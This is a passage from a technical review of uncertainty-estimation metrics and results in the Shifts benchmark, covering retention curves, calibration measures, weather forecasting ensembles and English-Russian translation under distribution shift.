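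For example, suppose four temperature forecasts have squared errors of 0.2, 0.5, 4 and 9. The table shows the curve when the uncertainty score ranks the forecasts correctly, and when it swaps the two with the largest errors.

| Share kept | Correct ranking | Two largest swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 75% | 1.175 | 2.425 |
| 100% | 3.425 | 3.425 |

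The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas below them. For the correct ranking, this gives

0.25 × (0/2 + 0.050 + 0.175 + 1.175 + 3.425/2) ≈ 0.78

The area for the swapped ranking is 1.09. The two curves differ only at 75%, where the second model replaces the error of 4 and keeps the error of 9.

Two reference curves show how good a ranking is for a given set of predictions. A random score gives, on average, a straight line from zero to 3.425, with an area of 1.71. A perfect ranking gives an area of 0.78, the lowest possible without better predictions.

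### Acceptable predictions and the F1-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues added a second curve that depends only on whether each prediction is acceptable, meaning that its error is at or below a fixed threshold. For temperature, the threshold is a squared error of 1, equivalent to an error of one degree, because most people can't feel a smaller difference. For vehicle motion, it corresponds to a deviation of about one metre. In classification, only correct labels are acceptable.

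The uncertainty score then acts as a classifier that labels the k most certain predictions acceptable. Let A be the number of acceptable predictions in the whole dataset, and let t be the number among the k that the model keeps. *Precision* is the share of kept predictions that are acceptable, and *recall* is the share of acceptable predictions that the model keeps:

P = t/k and R = t/A

The F1 score combines them:

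F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2t/(k + A)

The *F1-retention curve* plots F1 against k/N, and F1-AUC is the area under it, with higher values being better. In the example, the errors of 0.2 and 0.5 are acceptable and the other two are not. With the correct ranking, F1 is 0.67, 1, 0.80 and 0.67 as the model keeps one, two, three and four predictions. If the curve starts at zero, the trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.70.

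The two areas can disagree about which ranking mistake is worse:

| Errors, most certain prediction first | R-AUC | F1-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 4, 9 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 9, 4 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, 4, 0.5, 9 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Swapping the predictions with errors of 4 and 9 degrees doesn't affect F1-AUC, because both errors are unacceptable. Swapping those with errors of 0.5 and 4 degrees lowers it, because an unacceptable prediction now ranks above an acceptable one. R-AUC penalises the first swap more than the second because the difference in error is larger. F1-AUC suits a user who only needs to know whether a forecast is good enough, while R-AUC suits one for whom an error of 9 degrees is much worse than an error of 4.

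The organisers also report F1 at 95% retention, because a working system has to use one point on the curve and they wanted to reject no more than 5% of inputs. This figure depends mostly on accuracy. The precipitation ensemble was correct on 57.3% of the full evaluation set. At that accuracy, F1 at 95% retention would be about 71.5% with a random uncertainty score and 75.2% with a perfect one. The ensemble scored 73.2%.

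### What a low R-AUC can hide

R-AUC can fall because the predictions improve, the ranking improves, or both. If another model made squared errors half as large in the example above, but ranked the two largest in the wrong order, its R-AUC would be 0.55, which beats the first model's 0.78 despite the worse ranking. The organisers deliberately rewarded accuracy too, so a low R-AUC alone isn't evidence of a good uncertainty score.

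*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) gives an argument for combining the two. It warns that ROC-AUC can mislead when the models being compared make different predictions. For example, if a model made many new errors that were easy to detect, its ROC-AUC for detecting errors would rise even though the model had become worse.

The prediction-rejection ratio measures the ranking alone by calculating where R-AUC falls between its random and perfect values. In the example, the swapped ranking achieves (1.71 − 1.09)/(1.71 − 0.78), or about 67%, of the possible improvement over a random score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a study of language models, describes a similar correction for a related area.

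Malinin and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of R-AUC. If most errors have a similar size, the ranking hardly affects the area, and if all errors are equal, every ranking gives the same area. In regression, noise in the measured outcomes dominates the curve at low retention, because a good uncertainty score has already removed most of the systematic errors and those that remain are largely random. They introduced F1-AUC partly to reduce these problems.

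The assumption of a perfect human fallback is also unrealistic. An expert translator may come close to perfect, but no human can supply tomorrow's exact temperature or the path another driver is about to choose. If people made the same average error h on every input, this would add h/2 to every model's R-AUC and leave the order of the models unchanged. The assumption matters more when people struggle with the same inputs as the model. A human may not know which way the car at the T-junction will turn either, yet R-AUC counts the error as zero once the case is handed over.

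R-AUC therefore rewards an uncertainty score for flagging data uncertainty as well as knowledge uncertainty. This favours measures of total uncertainty, even though they may be worse at detecting shift.

R-AUC also depends on how much of the evaluation set is shifted. About half of the weather records are shifted, compared with 27% of the vehicle scenes. If shifted inputs were rare in deployment, the same model would have a different R-AUC and might rank differently against other models.

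### A flaw in a related area, and its repair

Research on *selective prediction*, in which a model may decline to answer, uses a similar measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions the model keeps. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk as the average error of the kept predictions. When the model in the example keeps three of its four forecasts, the risk is 4.7/3 = 1.57. The error-retention curve divides the same total error by all four forecasts, so its height is 4.7/4 = 1.175.

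Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this difference gives confident errors excessive weight in AURC. An error on the most certain prediction adds 1 to the error rate when the model keeps one prediction, 1/2 when it keeps two, and so on. Among 100 predictions, an error in first place adds about 7.5 times as much to AURC as an error in 51st place. If the number of errors were always divided by 100, it would add about twice as much to the area.

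This can reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout had a lower (better) AURC than another method's score, although the other method was more accurate and ranked its errors better. The other method was very confident in a few of its 446 errors, which raised its AURC substantially. The images in those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

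Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all predictions, and call the resulting area AUGRC. Ranking 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of six datasets. They note that the curve used to compute AUGRC corresponds to the error-retention curve, so their objection to AURC doesn't apply to R-AUC.

They also derive a formula for AUGRC when every prediction is simply right or wrong. Let a be the accuracy and D the ROC-AUC for detecting errors. Then

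AUGRC = (1 − D) a (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term is the penalty for an imperfect ranking, and the second is the area for a perfect one. The area always falls when either D or accuracy rises and the other stays the same.

This formula can separate the effects of accuracy and uncertainty ranking on R-AUC in the precipitation task. A single model had an average accuracy of 55.5% and an R-AUC of 0.180, while the ensemble had 57.3% and 0.164. The formula implies that ROC-AUC for detecting errors rose from about 67% to 70%. If only accuracy had improved, R-AUC would still have fallen to about 0.171, so roughly half of the ensemble's advantage in R-AUC came from better predictions.

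The formula also shows how little R-AUC rewards shift detection. The perfect shift detector described earlier, which only flags records as shifted or not, has a ROC-AUC of about 61% for detecting precipitation errors. With the ensemble's predictions, its R-AUC would be 0.187, compared with 0.164 for the ensemble's own confidence and 0.214 for a random score (lower is better).

According to its NeurIPS entry, the *Shifts Challenge* was meant to produce models that are robust to shift and can also detect it through uncertainty estimates. The scoring fits this aim poorly, because an entrant with a perfect shift detector could have lost to one whose uncertainty score barely distinguished shifted from unshifted data. Malinin and colleagues reported ROC-AUC for shift detection separately in their paper, so readers can see how it differs from the competition score.

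### Why F1-AUC can fall as accuracy rises

Traub and colleagues found a more serious problem with F1-AUC. It penalises an excellent model at low retention for leaving out good predictions. If every prediction is acceptable and the model keeps half of them, precision is 1 but recall is only 0.5, so F1 is 0.67 even though the model has made no mistakes. When fewer predictions are acceptable, a model that ranks them perfectly can reach full recall at a lower retention.

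If a is the share of acceptable predictions, the highest possible F1-AUC is

2a [1 + ln((1 + 1/a)/4)]

For a model that assigns higher uncertainty to every wrong prediction than to any acceptable one, F1-AUC rises to about 71.5% when the fraction of acceptable predictions, a, is 0.56. It then falls to 67.9% when a is 0.8 and 61.4% when every prediction is acceptable. A model that makes no errors therefore gets a lower F1-AUC than one that is wrong on 44% of inputs but ranks its predictions perfectly by uncertainty.

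The vehicle results in *Shifts* may show this flaw. For one ensemble of five networks, the main error measure was 58 on Moscow scenes and 95 on the shifted evaluation scenes. F1 at 95% retention fell from 90.2% to 87.5%, but F1-AUC rose slightly, from 65.0% to 65.6%. Better ranking on the shifted scenes could also have contributed to the rise, but the flaw should appear when most predictions are acceptable, as they were here.

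The flaw affects comparisons between models with different accuracy, but not comparisons between uncertainty scores for the same predictions. With the predictions fixed, moving an acceptable prediction above an unacceptable one always raises the area, so F1-AUC is still a fair way to compare, for example, total and knowledge uncertainty from one ensemble.

*Shifts 2.0* (2022), the benchmark's successor, kept both kinds of curve. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (2022) adapted them to brain scans by drawing a separate curve for each patient, again with random and ideal curves for comparison.

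### Measures that use the size of the uncertainty

R-AUC and F1-AUC use uncertainty scores only to rank predictions. If a forecaster divided every predicted variance by 100, neither area would change, but the stated uncertainty would be far too small. Yandex Research invited proposals for additional measures during the competition. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) suggests several for temperature forecasts, some of which directly check the size of the stated uncertainty.

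The simplest measure is the ratio of the root-mean-square error to the square root of the average predicted variance, which should be close to 1. Lakara and colleagues plot this ratio at every level of retention. For the benchmark's boosted trees, the ensemble's ratio was much closer to 1 than a single model's.

A more detailed check, which they took from earlier work, sorts the predictions by variance and divides them into bins. In each bin, it compares the typical error with the predicted standard deviation:

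ENCE = average over bins of |predicted deviation − actual error| / predicted deviation

The result was 1.08 for the ensemble and 3.55 for the single model. An average above 1 is possible only if the errors in some bins are more than twice their predicted size. So the ensemble gave better uncertainty estimates, but even its variances were far too small for some groups of forecasts.

A model could score a perfect ENCE of zero by giving every forecast the same variance, provided that variance matched the average squared error. Its uncertainty would then be useless for separating safe forecasts from risky ones. Lakara and colleagues therefore add a term that shrinks as the predicted standard deviations vary more, then take the logarithm of the sum. For the ensemble, this term is 2.58, more than twice the calibration error of 1.08. More variation in the uncertainty thus improves the combined score,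 whether or not the variation is justified.

They also propose a new uncertainty score, LL-FU, for a forecast with mean μ and variance σ²:

max(0, ½ ln(2πσ²)) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²)

On the development data, ranking the ensemble's predictions by LL-FU instead of total variance raised F1-AUC from 52.2% to 70.1% and lowered R-AUC from 1.27 to 0.58. But x appears to be the true temperature, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. If so, LL-FU can be computed only after the outcome is known, too late to warn a user. A single model's results support this reading of x. Ranking its forecasts by variance gave an F1-AUC of 44.3%, while ranking them by LL-FU, with the same means and variances, gave 68.7%. The ensemble's 70.1% is also suspiciously close to 71.5%, the highest value possible at any accuracy.

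Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They ask whether a measure ranks models by how useful their predictions would be for real decisions. Suppose consulting an expert about a forecast is as undesirable as a squared error of 4. The user should then keep the forecast if its predicted variance is at most 4, and consult the expert otherwise. If a model's variances are all 100 times too large, the user will consult the expert far too often, but R-AUC won't change.

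They call a measure *decision-aligned* if it ranks predictions in the same order as their average usefulness under some weighting of the possible costs. They prove that R-AUC fails this test for selective prediction with a fixed cost, for yes-or-no decisions with unequal costs, and for choosing the k most promising cases from a list. They recommend choosing a realistic range of costs and averaging usefulness over it.

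R-AUC suits decisions in which a team of experts can check only a fixed share of cases. The team needs to know which cases are most uncertain, so only the order of the uncertainty scores matters. The height of the error-retention curve at a given share is the average error that remains after those checks, assuming the experts are always right. R-AUC averages this error over every share from 0% to 100%, with equal weight. That weighting is hard to defend for a benchmark whose organisers wanted to reject at most 5% of inputs, because most of the area comes from much higher rejection rates.

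## Weather forecasting: the best error detector is not the best shift detector

Malinin and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on the weather data, three for temperature and five for precipitation. They measured how well each score ranked errors and separated shifted records from in-domain ones. In their main comparison, total uncertainty was slightly better at ranking errors, while knowledge uncertainty was much better at detecting shift. For temperature, however, total uncertainty's advantage in ranking errors depends on the choice of retention curve.

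### The forecasting task

The ten million records come from about 8,000 weather stations, which typically report every three hours. One of the nine precipitation classes is a clear sky, and the other eight combine a partly cloudy or cloudy sky with rain, sleet, snow or no precipitation.

Most of the 123 features come from three forecasting systems, GFS, CMC and WRF. They include each system's forecast of the temperature two metres above the ground, so a model mainly learns to combine and correct existing forecasts. Other features give the height of the sun, the location's altitude, and its usual temperature and pressure.

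The evaluation set has 561,105 in-domain records from tropical, dry and mild climates, and 576,626 shifted records from snowy and polar climates. Fewer than 9% of the shifted records are polar, so the results mostly apply to snowy climates in early summer. These records are warmer on average than the training data, which come largely from the northern winter.

*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the recorded temperatures as accurate only to within one degree. Measurement error alone will therefore put some forecasts near the one-degree threshold for an acceptable error on the wrong side of it.

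### Boosted trees, neural networks and both together

The organisers' main baseline is an ensemble of ten CatBoost models. Each model has 20,000 trees for temperature, where it predicts a mean and a variance, and 10,000 for precipitation. Malinin and colleagues also trained FT-Transformers, neural networks designed for tables. They tested these networks singly, with Monte Carlo dropout, and as a deep ensemble, then combined the deep ensemble with the CatBoost ensemble.

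The table shows the temperature results on the evaluation data. The last column is half the mean squared error, which is the R-AUC that a random uncertainty score would give on average. Lower is better for both RMSE (root-mean-square error, in degrees Celsius) and R-AUC.

| Model | RMSE, in-domain | RMSE, shifted | R-AUC | R-AUC with a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CatBoost model | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.320 | 2.33 |
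| CatBoost ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 | 1.335 | 2.00 |
| One FT-Transformer | 1.62 | 2.40 | 1.386 | 2.10 |
| FT-Transformer with dropout | 1.59 | 2.34 | 1.321 | 2.02 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.168 | 1.84 |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.151 | 1.82 |

Using ten CatBoost models instead of one reduced R-AUC by 42%. More accurate forecasts explain only about a third of this reduction, and better ranking explains the rest. With a random score, the more accurate forecasts would have reduced R-AUC from 2.33 to 2.00.

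In the same comparison, a single CatBoost model's predicted variance ranked the squared errors hardly better than chance. This fits the large calibration error that Lakara and colleagues found for a single model. A single FT-Transformer did much better, with an R-AUC well below that of a random score.

The boosted and neural ensembles were almost equally accurate on familiar climates, but the neural ensemble's error was 0.13 degrees lower on shifted records. Combining the two gave the best R-AUC. The combination was also best for precipitation, with an R-AUC of 0.156, compared with 0.158 for the FT-Transformers alone and 0.164 for CatBoost alone.

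### Which score detects what

The next table compares the scores on the evaluation data. F1-AUC measures error detection and ROC-AUC measures shift detection. Both are in per cent, and higher is better. Total variance, confidence and entropy measure total uncertainty, and the other scores measure knowledge uncertainty.

| Task and score | CatBoost, F1-AUC | CatBoost, ROC-AUC | FT-Transformer, F1-AUC | FT-Transformer, ROC-AUC |
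|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: total variance | 52.4 | 66.0 | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Temperature: variance of the means | 49.8 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 68.8 |
| Temperature: EPKL | 50.4 | 79.9 | 53.6 | 67.7 |
| Precipitation: negative confidence | 58.2 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 30.7 |
| Precipitation: entropy | 57.9 | 66.8 | 58.6 | 70.4 |
| Precipitation: mutual information | 57.0 | 83.4 | 55.7 | 76.5 |
| Precipitation: EPKL | 57.0 | 83.6 | 55.6 | 76.4 |
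| Precipitation: RMI | 56.9 | 83.7 | 55.5 | 76.4 |

For the CatBoost ensemble, every measure of total uncertainty detected errors better than every measure of knowledge uncertainty, but detected shift worse. This is because total uncertainty includes uncertainty from noise, which causes errors even in familiar weather.

Suppose the temperature ensemble makes two forecasts, one for a stormy day in a familiar climate and one for a calm day in an unfamiliar climate. For the stormy day, the members nearly agree, so the variance of their means is only 0.1, but they predict a noise variance of 4. For the calm day, both variances are 1. The total variance is 4.1 for the stormy day and 2 for the calm one. If these estimates are right, the stormy forecast will have the larger squared error on average, so total variance ranks the two correctly for detecting errors.

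But a shift detector should score the calm day higher. The variance of the means does, with a score of 1 for the calm day and 0.1 for the other. EPKL measures the members' disagreement relative to the noise, so it separates the two days even more, with scores of 1 and 0.025. This may be why EPKL detected the temperature shift slightly better than the variance of the means.

F1-AUC has a narrow range, so small differences in it matter more than they appear to. At the precipitation ensemble's accuracy of 57.3%, a random score would give an F1-AUC of 48.3% and a perfect one 71.5%. Confidence covers 43% of that distance and RMI covers 37%. For shift detection, where ROC-AUC runs from 50% for guessing to 100%, confidence covers 32% of the distance and RMI covers 67%. Using only RMI for the CatBoost ensemble would therefore lose little error detection, while using only confidence would lose much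 of the ability to detect shift.

### A different result with R-AUC

The best score for detecting errors in temperature forecasts can depend on the error measure. Lakara and colleagues compared the CatBoost ensemble's scores on the development data. Total variance had a better F1-AUC than EPKL (52.2% against 50.5%), but EPKL had a better R-AUC (1.227 against 1.271). EPKL, the best shift detector, also had the best R-AUC of all the scores they tested except LL-FU, which seems to require the true temperature.

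A likely explanation is that R-AUC, unlike F1-AUC, accounts for the size of each error. If the largest errors tend to occur in unfamiliar weather, a score that ranks unfamiliar records as most uncertain will remove those errors early. The score can then have a good R-AUC even if it often fails to distinguish an error of half a degree from one of two degrees.

Ranking the forecasts by the noise estimate alone (the mean of the predicted variances) gave an F1-AUC of 49.5% and an R-AUC of 1.419, both worse than the scores from ranking them by the variance of the means. Total variance has a good F1-AUC because it combines the two measures.

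The published R-AUC values for the temperature ensemble, including the 1.335 on the evaluation data, were probably calculated with EPKL, although Malinin and colleagues say that they used total variance. They report an R-AUC of 1.227 on the development data, and Lakara and colleagues got that value from the organisers' pretrained models with EPKL, not total variance. The published F1-AUC, however, does match total variance.

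### Weaker shift detection by the neural ensemble

The FT-Transformer ensemble forecast more accurately than the CatBoost ensemble but was worse at detecting shift. Its best ROC-AUC for temperature was 68.8%, compared with 79.9% for CatBoost. Total variance gave it 65.0%, so separating out the knowledge uncertainty helped only slightly. Combining the two ensembles gave 79.3% with EPKL, slightly below CatBoost alone.

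One possible reason is that the networks generalized better to the new climates. If the networks in an ensemble kept making similar, fairly accurate forecasts there, they would disagree less, and the shift would be harder to detect. The lower error on shifted records is consistent with this explanation, but Malinin and colleagues did not test it.

The neural ensemble's ROC-AUC of 30.7% for negative confidence is probably a mistake. It would mean that the ensemble was usually more confident on shifted records than on familiar ones, but the entropy of the same predictions gave 70.4%. Confidence and entropy normally rank predictions in a similar order, and for CatBoost their results differ by less than a point. Reversing the sign of the neural ensemble's score would give 69.3%, close to the entropy result. The development data and the combined ensemble show the same pattern, so a reversed sign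 seems much more likely than a real effect. The F1-AUC for confidence looks normal, which suggests that the error affected only the shift-detection results.

A weaker shift can be easier to detect than a stronger one. Malinin and colleagues consider the shifted development records closer to the training data than the shifted evaluation records. The CatBoost ensemble's temperature error was lower on the development records, at 2.12 degrees compared with 2.37 on the evaluation records. Yet EPKL detected the development records better, with a ROC-AUC of 85.3% compared with 79.9%.

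### Separating the season from the climate

To separate the effects of season and climate, Malinin and colleagues retrained the CatBoost models after adding records from the missing climates, the missing months or both. The table shows the results on the shifted evaluation records.

| Records added to the training data | Remaining shift | Temperature RMSE, one model | Temperature RMSE, ensemble | Precipitation accuracy, ensemble |
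|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Season and climate | 2.60 | 2.37 | 46.7% |
| Missing climates | Season | 2.62 | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| Missing months | Climate | 2.28 | 2.16 | 50.2% |
| Both | None | 2.15 | 2.04 | 53.0% |

For temperature, adding the missing months helped the ensemble about twice as much as adding the missing climates, which did not help a model used on its own. For precipitation, the two additions helped the ensemble almost equally. The extra records barely changed the ensemble's temperature error on the in-domain development set, which stayed between 1.51 and 1.54 degrees.

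Even with both additions, the extra data removed only 0.33 of the original 0.85 degree gap between the error on the shifted records and the in-domain error. For precipitation, it recovered 6.3 of the 21.5 percentage points lost. Much of the apparent damage from the shift may therefore come from weather that is harder to predict from these features. This would also help explain why total variance detects the shift better than guessing, since noisier records should have a higher total variance.

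Malinin and colleagues label the last run "no shift", but some shift may remain. Judging by their names, one of the added sets contains new climates in the original months, and the other contains the original climates in new months. A snowy climate in June could therefore still be a new combination, and training on such records might reduce the error further. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the uncertainty scores responded more to the season or to the climate.

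### The winning entries

The competition used only the temperature task. According to Yandex Research's *Weather Prediction*, R-AUC alone determined the ranking, although the leaderboard also listed ROC-AUC.

Ivan Bondarenko won with an ensemble of 20 neural networks and an R-AUC of 1.141. Each network has 18 hidden layers, a large number for tabular data. The networks are *self-normalizing*, which means their activation function and starting weights keep signals at a stable scale from layer to layer. This prevents the training signal from fading before it reaches the early layers.

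Bondarenko replaced missing values with −1, sorted each feature into bins and removed linear correlations between the features. Each network in the ensemble learned two related tasks. At the twelfth layer, it learned to place records with similar temperatures close together, using broad temperature classes. At the eighteenth, it learned to predict the mean and standard deviation of the temperature. Each network trained on a different split of the data, with the temperature classes balanced.

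Bondarenko's variants took the top three places among the 73 submissions in the evaluation phase. Removing the binning of features raised R-AUC only slightly, from 1.1406 to 1.1415. Also replacing the twelfth-layer task with ordinary classification raised it to 1.153. These are single results, so small differences may be due to chance.

CabbeanWeather, a team of Stepan Andreev and Andrey Elnikov, won second prize with an R-AUC of 1.158. The team's code repository, StepanA's *ShiftsChallenge*, lists three models for temperature and two for uncertainty. The forecast is the mean of the three temperature models. The code blends the uncertainty models' outputs, then adjusts the result for the standard deviation of the temperature forecasts and for differences in the feature distributions. The second adjustment presumably raises the uncertainty where the evaluation inputs differ from the training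 data. If so, it adds some information about p(x) to a score that otherwise depends on the models' predictions.

The KDDI Research team of Ryoichi Kojima, Guillaume Habault, Roberto Legaspi and Shinya Wada took third prize with a score of 1.159. The leaderboard lists their method as "more seed ens", which suggests an ensemble with additional random seeds. Gilda, Bhandari and colleagues, who also took part, reported in *Regularizations Are All You Need* that an ensemble of Bayesian models and a careful split of the training set gave preliminary improvements over standard libraries.

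The prizewinning scores were close to each other and well below the official baseline of 1.335, which ranked 55th. But the organisers' own combined ensemble had an R-AUC of 1.151, which would have placed third among the submissions. Bondarenko's best entry improved on that score by less than 1%. Adding an ensemble of neural networks to the boosted trees therefore seems to give much of the winners' advantage over the baseline.

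Bondarenko interprets the win as evidence that deep networks will overtake older methods on tabular data, as they did on images. One argument for this is that decision trees extrapolate poorly, which the neural ensemble's lower error on shifted weather data supports. But Bondarenko concedes that one competition is too little evidence for the general conclusion.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 tabular datasets. Some of the models are *foundation models*, which are networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. The foundation models were competitive with or better than the others on datasets with up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks still did best on larger ones. The weather task has three million training rows, so boosted trees remain a reasonable choice for problems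 of its size.

### Later work with the data

Researchers and software developers have since used the weather data for other purposes. The whylogs library, which monitors changes in data, offers a reduced version as example data under the name *Weather Forecast Dataset*. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) uses the temperature task to test a new network design under shift. *TabReD* (2024) also includes a weather dataset with temperature as the target, but this is a separate collection with 98 features and a time-based split.

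The most extensive follow-up, *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023), concerns accuracy. It uses the original split to compare ordinary training of a neural network with nine methods meant to make it robust to shift. For example, Group DRO concentrates on the group of training data with the highest loss, and CORAL penalises differences between the features that the network computes for different groups. Such methods usually need to know which group each training record belongs to, which the Shifts organisers had intended to be used only for analysis.

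None of the nine alternatives to ordinary training clearly helped. Ordinary training had a mean absolute error of 1.741 degrees on shifted records, and the alternatives ranged from 1.734 to 1.770. The best alternative improved on ordinary training by less than the variation between its own runs. Good results on the shifted development data did not reliably carry over to the shifted evaluation data.

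Kolesnikov's ordinary network had a mean absolute error of 1.35 degrees on familiar records, much worse than the 1.11 of the CatBoost ensemble of boosted trees. On shifted records, the two were almost equal, at 1.74 and 1.75. This again suggests that networks lose less accuracy than boosted trees when the climate and season change. However, Kolesnikov tuned the network on shifted development data, while Malinin and colleagues tuned CatBoost on in-domain data. This may explain part of the difference.

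## Machine translation: informal language and a track without a winner

A weather model outputs one temperature or one of nine classes, but a translation model outputs a whole sentence. The sentence is a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and each token affects which ones can follow. Many different sequences can be correct. If a model divides its probability between "The film was dull" and "The movie was boring", its uncertainty is only about the wording.

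The entropy of such a prediction is a sum over every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens, so the sum is impossible to compute. Practical scores use a few likely translations instead.

### Scoring a chain of tokens

Most translation systems write from left to right. If x is the source sentence and y_<l stands for the tokens written before position l, the probability of a translation y with L tokens is

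P(y|x) = Π_l P(y_l | y_<l, x)

The usual uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood per token:

U = −(1/L) ln P(y|x)

Without the division by L, long sentences would look uncertain merely because their probabilities are products of more terms. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token translation has a probability of 0.512 and a 25-token one has 0.004, but both have a score of 0.223. *Perplexity*, another common measure, is the exponential of this score and ranks translations in the same order.

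Malinin and Gales compare two ways of extending the score to an ensemble. One averages the members' probabilities at each token and then multiplies the averages. The other multiplies the probabilities within each member and then averages the products. Suppose two members assign these probabilities to the same three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.360 |
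| Member B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.360 |
| Average at each token | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.392 |

Averaging at each token gives a probability of 0.392 and a score of 0.312, while averaging whole sentences gives 0.360 and 0.341. In tests with ten networks, averaging at each token produced slightly better translations. Malinin and Gales suspect this is because the networks also generate translations one token at a time.

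Reverse mutual information (RMI), one of the disagreement scores, has a version for whole sentences:

RMI ≈ (1/L) (1/M) Σ_m ln [P(y|x) / P_m(y|x)]

In the example, it is 0.028 if the ensemble averages its members' probabilities at each token. It is zero if the ensemble averages their probabilities for whole sentences, because both members give the full sentence the same probability. RMI can be estimated from translations that the ensemble has already produced, whereas the corresponding estimate of mutual information requires separate samples from every member.

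Translation systems typically use *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and ends with a short list of complete ones. Malinin and Gales average the score over this list, giving more weight to the more likely translations. They detected shift better when they made the weights more even than the probabilities imply, perhaps because several translations on the list can be equally good.

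### News for training, Reddit for testing

The translation track of the Shifts competition tested models that translate English into Russian. The training data were 62 million sentence pairs from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation, mostly formal text from news and parliaments. The in-domain evaluation set had 3,000 sentences from the news service Global Voices, and the shifted set had 3,063 sentences from Reddit comments.

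Professional editors first corrected the Reddit sentences, with instructions to keep the informal style, and translators then wrote Russian versions. The models had to translate the uncorrected English. Yandex staff also marked each sentence with any of seven flags that applied:

- missing or wrong punctuation
- spelling errors
- wrong capitalisation
- ungrammatical or broken phrasing
- slang, such as "idk" for "I don't know"
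- emojis
- tags, such as markup for usernames

BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, scores a whole set of translations from 0 to 100 by comparing their words and phrases with those of reference translations. Malinin and colleagues needed a measure for single sentences, so they used a related one called GLEU. It is the number of runs of one to four words that a translation shares with its reference, divided by the number of such runs in whichever text has more.

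A model could submit several translations of a sentence with confidence weights that add up to one. *Expected GLEU*, or eGLEU, is the weighted average, here for N sentences with H translations each:

eGLEU = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_h w_ih GLEU_ih

For example, two translations with GLEU scores of 40 and 20 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an eGLEU of 34. According to Yandex Research's *Machine Translation*, the competition defined the error as 100 − eGLEU and ranked entries by R-AUC alone, calculated on the news and Reddit data together.

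GLEU gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. A model can therefore be rightly confident in a translation that the retention curve counts as a large error.

### How little the ensemble added

The organisers' baseline is an ensemble of three Transformers, the standard type of network for translation. Each Transformer produces five translations per sentence. The baseline's uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the five translations, which measures total uncertainty.

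| Measure | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, news | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| BLEU, Reddit | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| R-AUC, evaluation data (lower is better) | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| ROC-AUC, evaluation data | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| ROC-AUC, development data | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The ensemble improved BLEU by about half a point on both kinds of text, so the gap between them stayed at 8.5 points. It improved detection of Reddit sentences by less than a percentage point.

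The ensemble lowered R-AUC from 34.80 to 34.57, and nearly all of this small gain came from better translations. A random uncertainty score gives an R-AUC of half the average error, which is 36.62 for a single model and 36.40 for the ensemble. That difference of 0.22 accounts for almost all of the 0.23 improvement, so the ensemble's uncertainty score ranked its errors about as well as a single model's did.

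Even a much better ranking of Reddit against news would have improved R-AUC only slightly. The average error is 69 on news and 76 on Reddit, so replacing a Reddit translation with the reference helps only slightly more than replacing a news translation. With the ensemble's translations, a score that separated the two sources perfectly but ordered the sentences at random within each would have an R-AUC of 35.5, worse than the ensemble's actual 34.6. As in the weather track, perfect shift detection would have done worse than a score that predicts errors better.

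The ensemble could have improved more by choosing better among the five translations. If it had always put its full weight on the translation with the highest GLEU, its average GLEU would have risen from 27.2 to 33.3.

No entry in the competition beat this baseline, and Yandex Research gave no reason.

### The effect of sentence length

The ROC-AUC of 80.1% may partly reflect sentence length. The news sentences in the evaluation set average 25.1 English words, and the Reddit sentences average 16.1. A score that depends on length will differ between the two groups even if it does not respond to slang and misspellings.

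In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores depend on length in translations by large language models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The negative log-likelihood of the whole translation rose with length. The per-token score fell with length, although dividing by length is meant to remove this effect. Translation quality hardly depended on length.

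If the Shifts baseline behaves in the same way, whether sentence length helps or hurts detection depends on whether the score is per token. A per-token score would tend to be higher on short Reddit sentences, making detection look better. An unnormalised score would tend to be lower on them, so the ensemble would have reached 80.1% despite their length. Malinin and colleagues describe the score only as the negative log-likelihood averaged over five translations, without specifying whether it is per token.

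The development data don't show whether short sentences helped detection. The difference in length is smaller there (24.5 words against 17.2) and so is the ROC-AUC, as one would expect if short sentences helped. But the development news also comes from a different source, which alone could change the ROC-AUC. Although the shift was harder to detect in the development data, the loss of quality was larger. The ensemble's BLEU was 11.7 points lower on Reddit than on news, compared with 8.5 points lower in the evaluation data.

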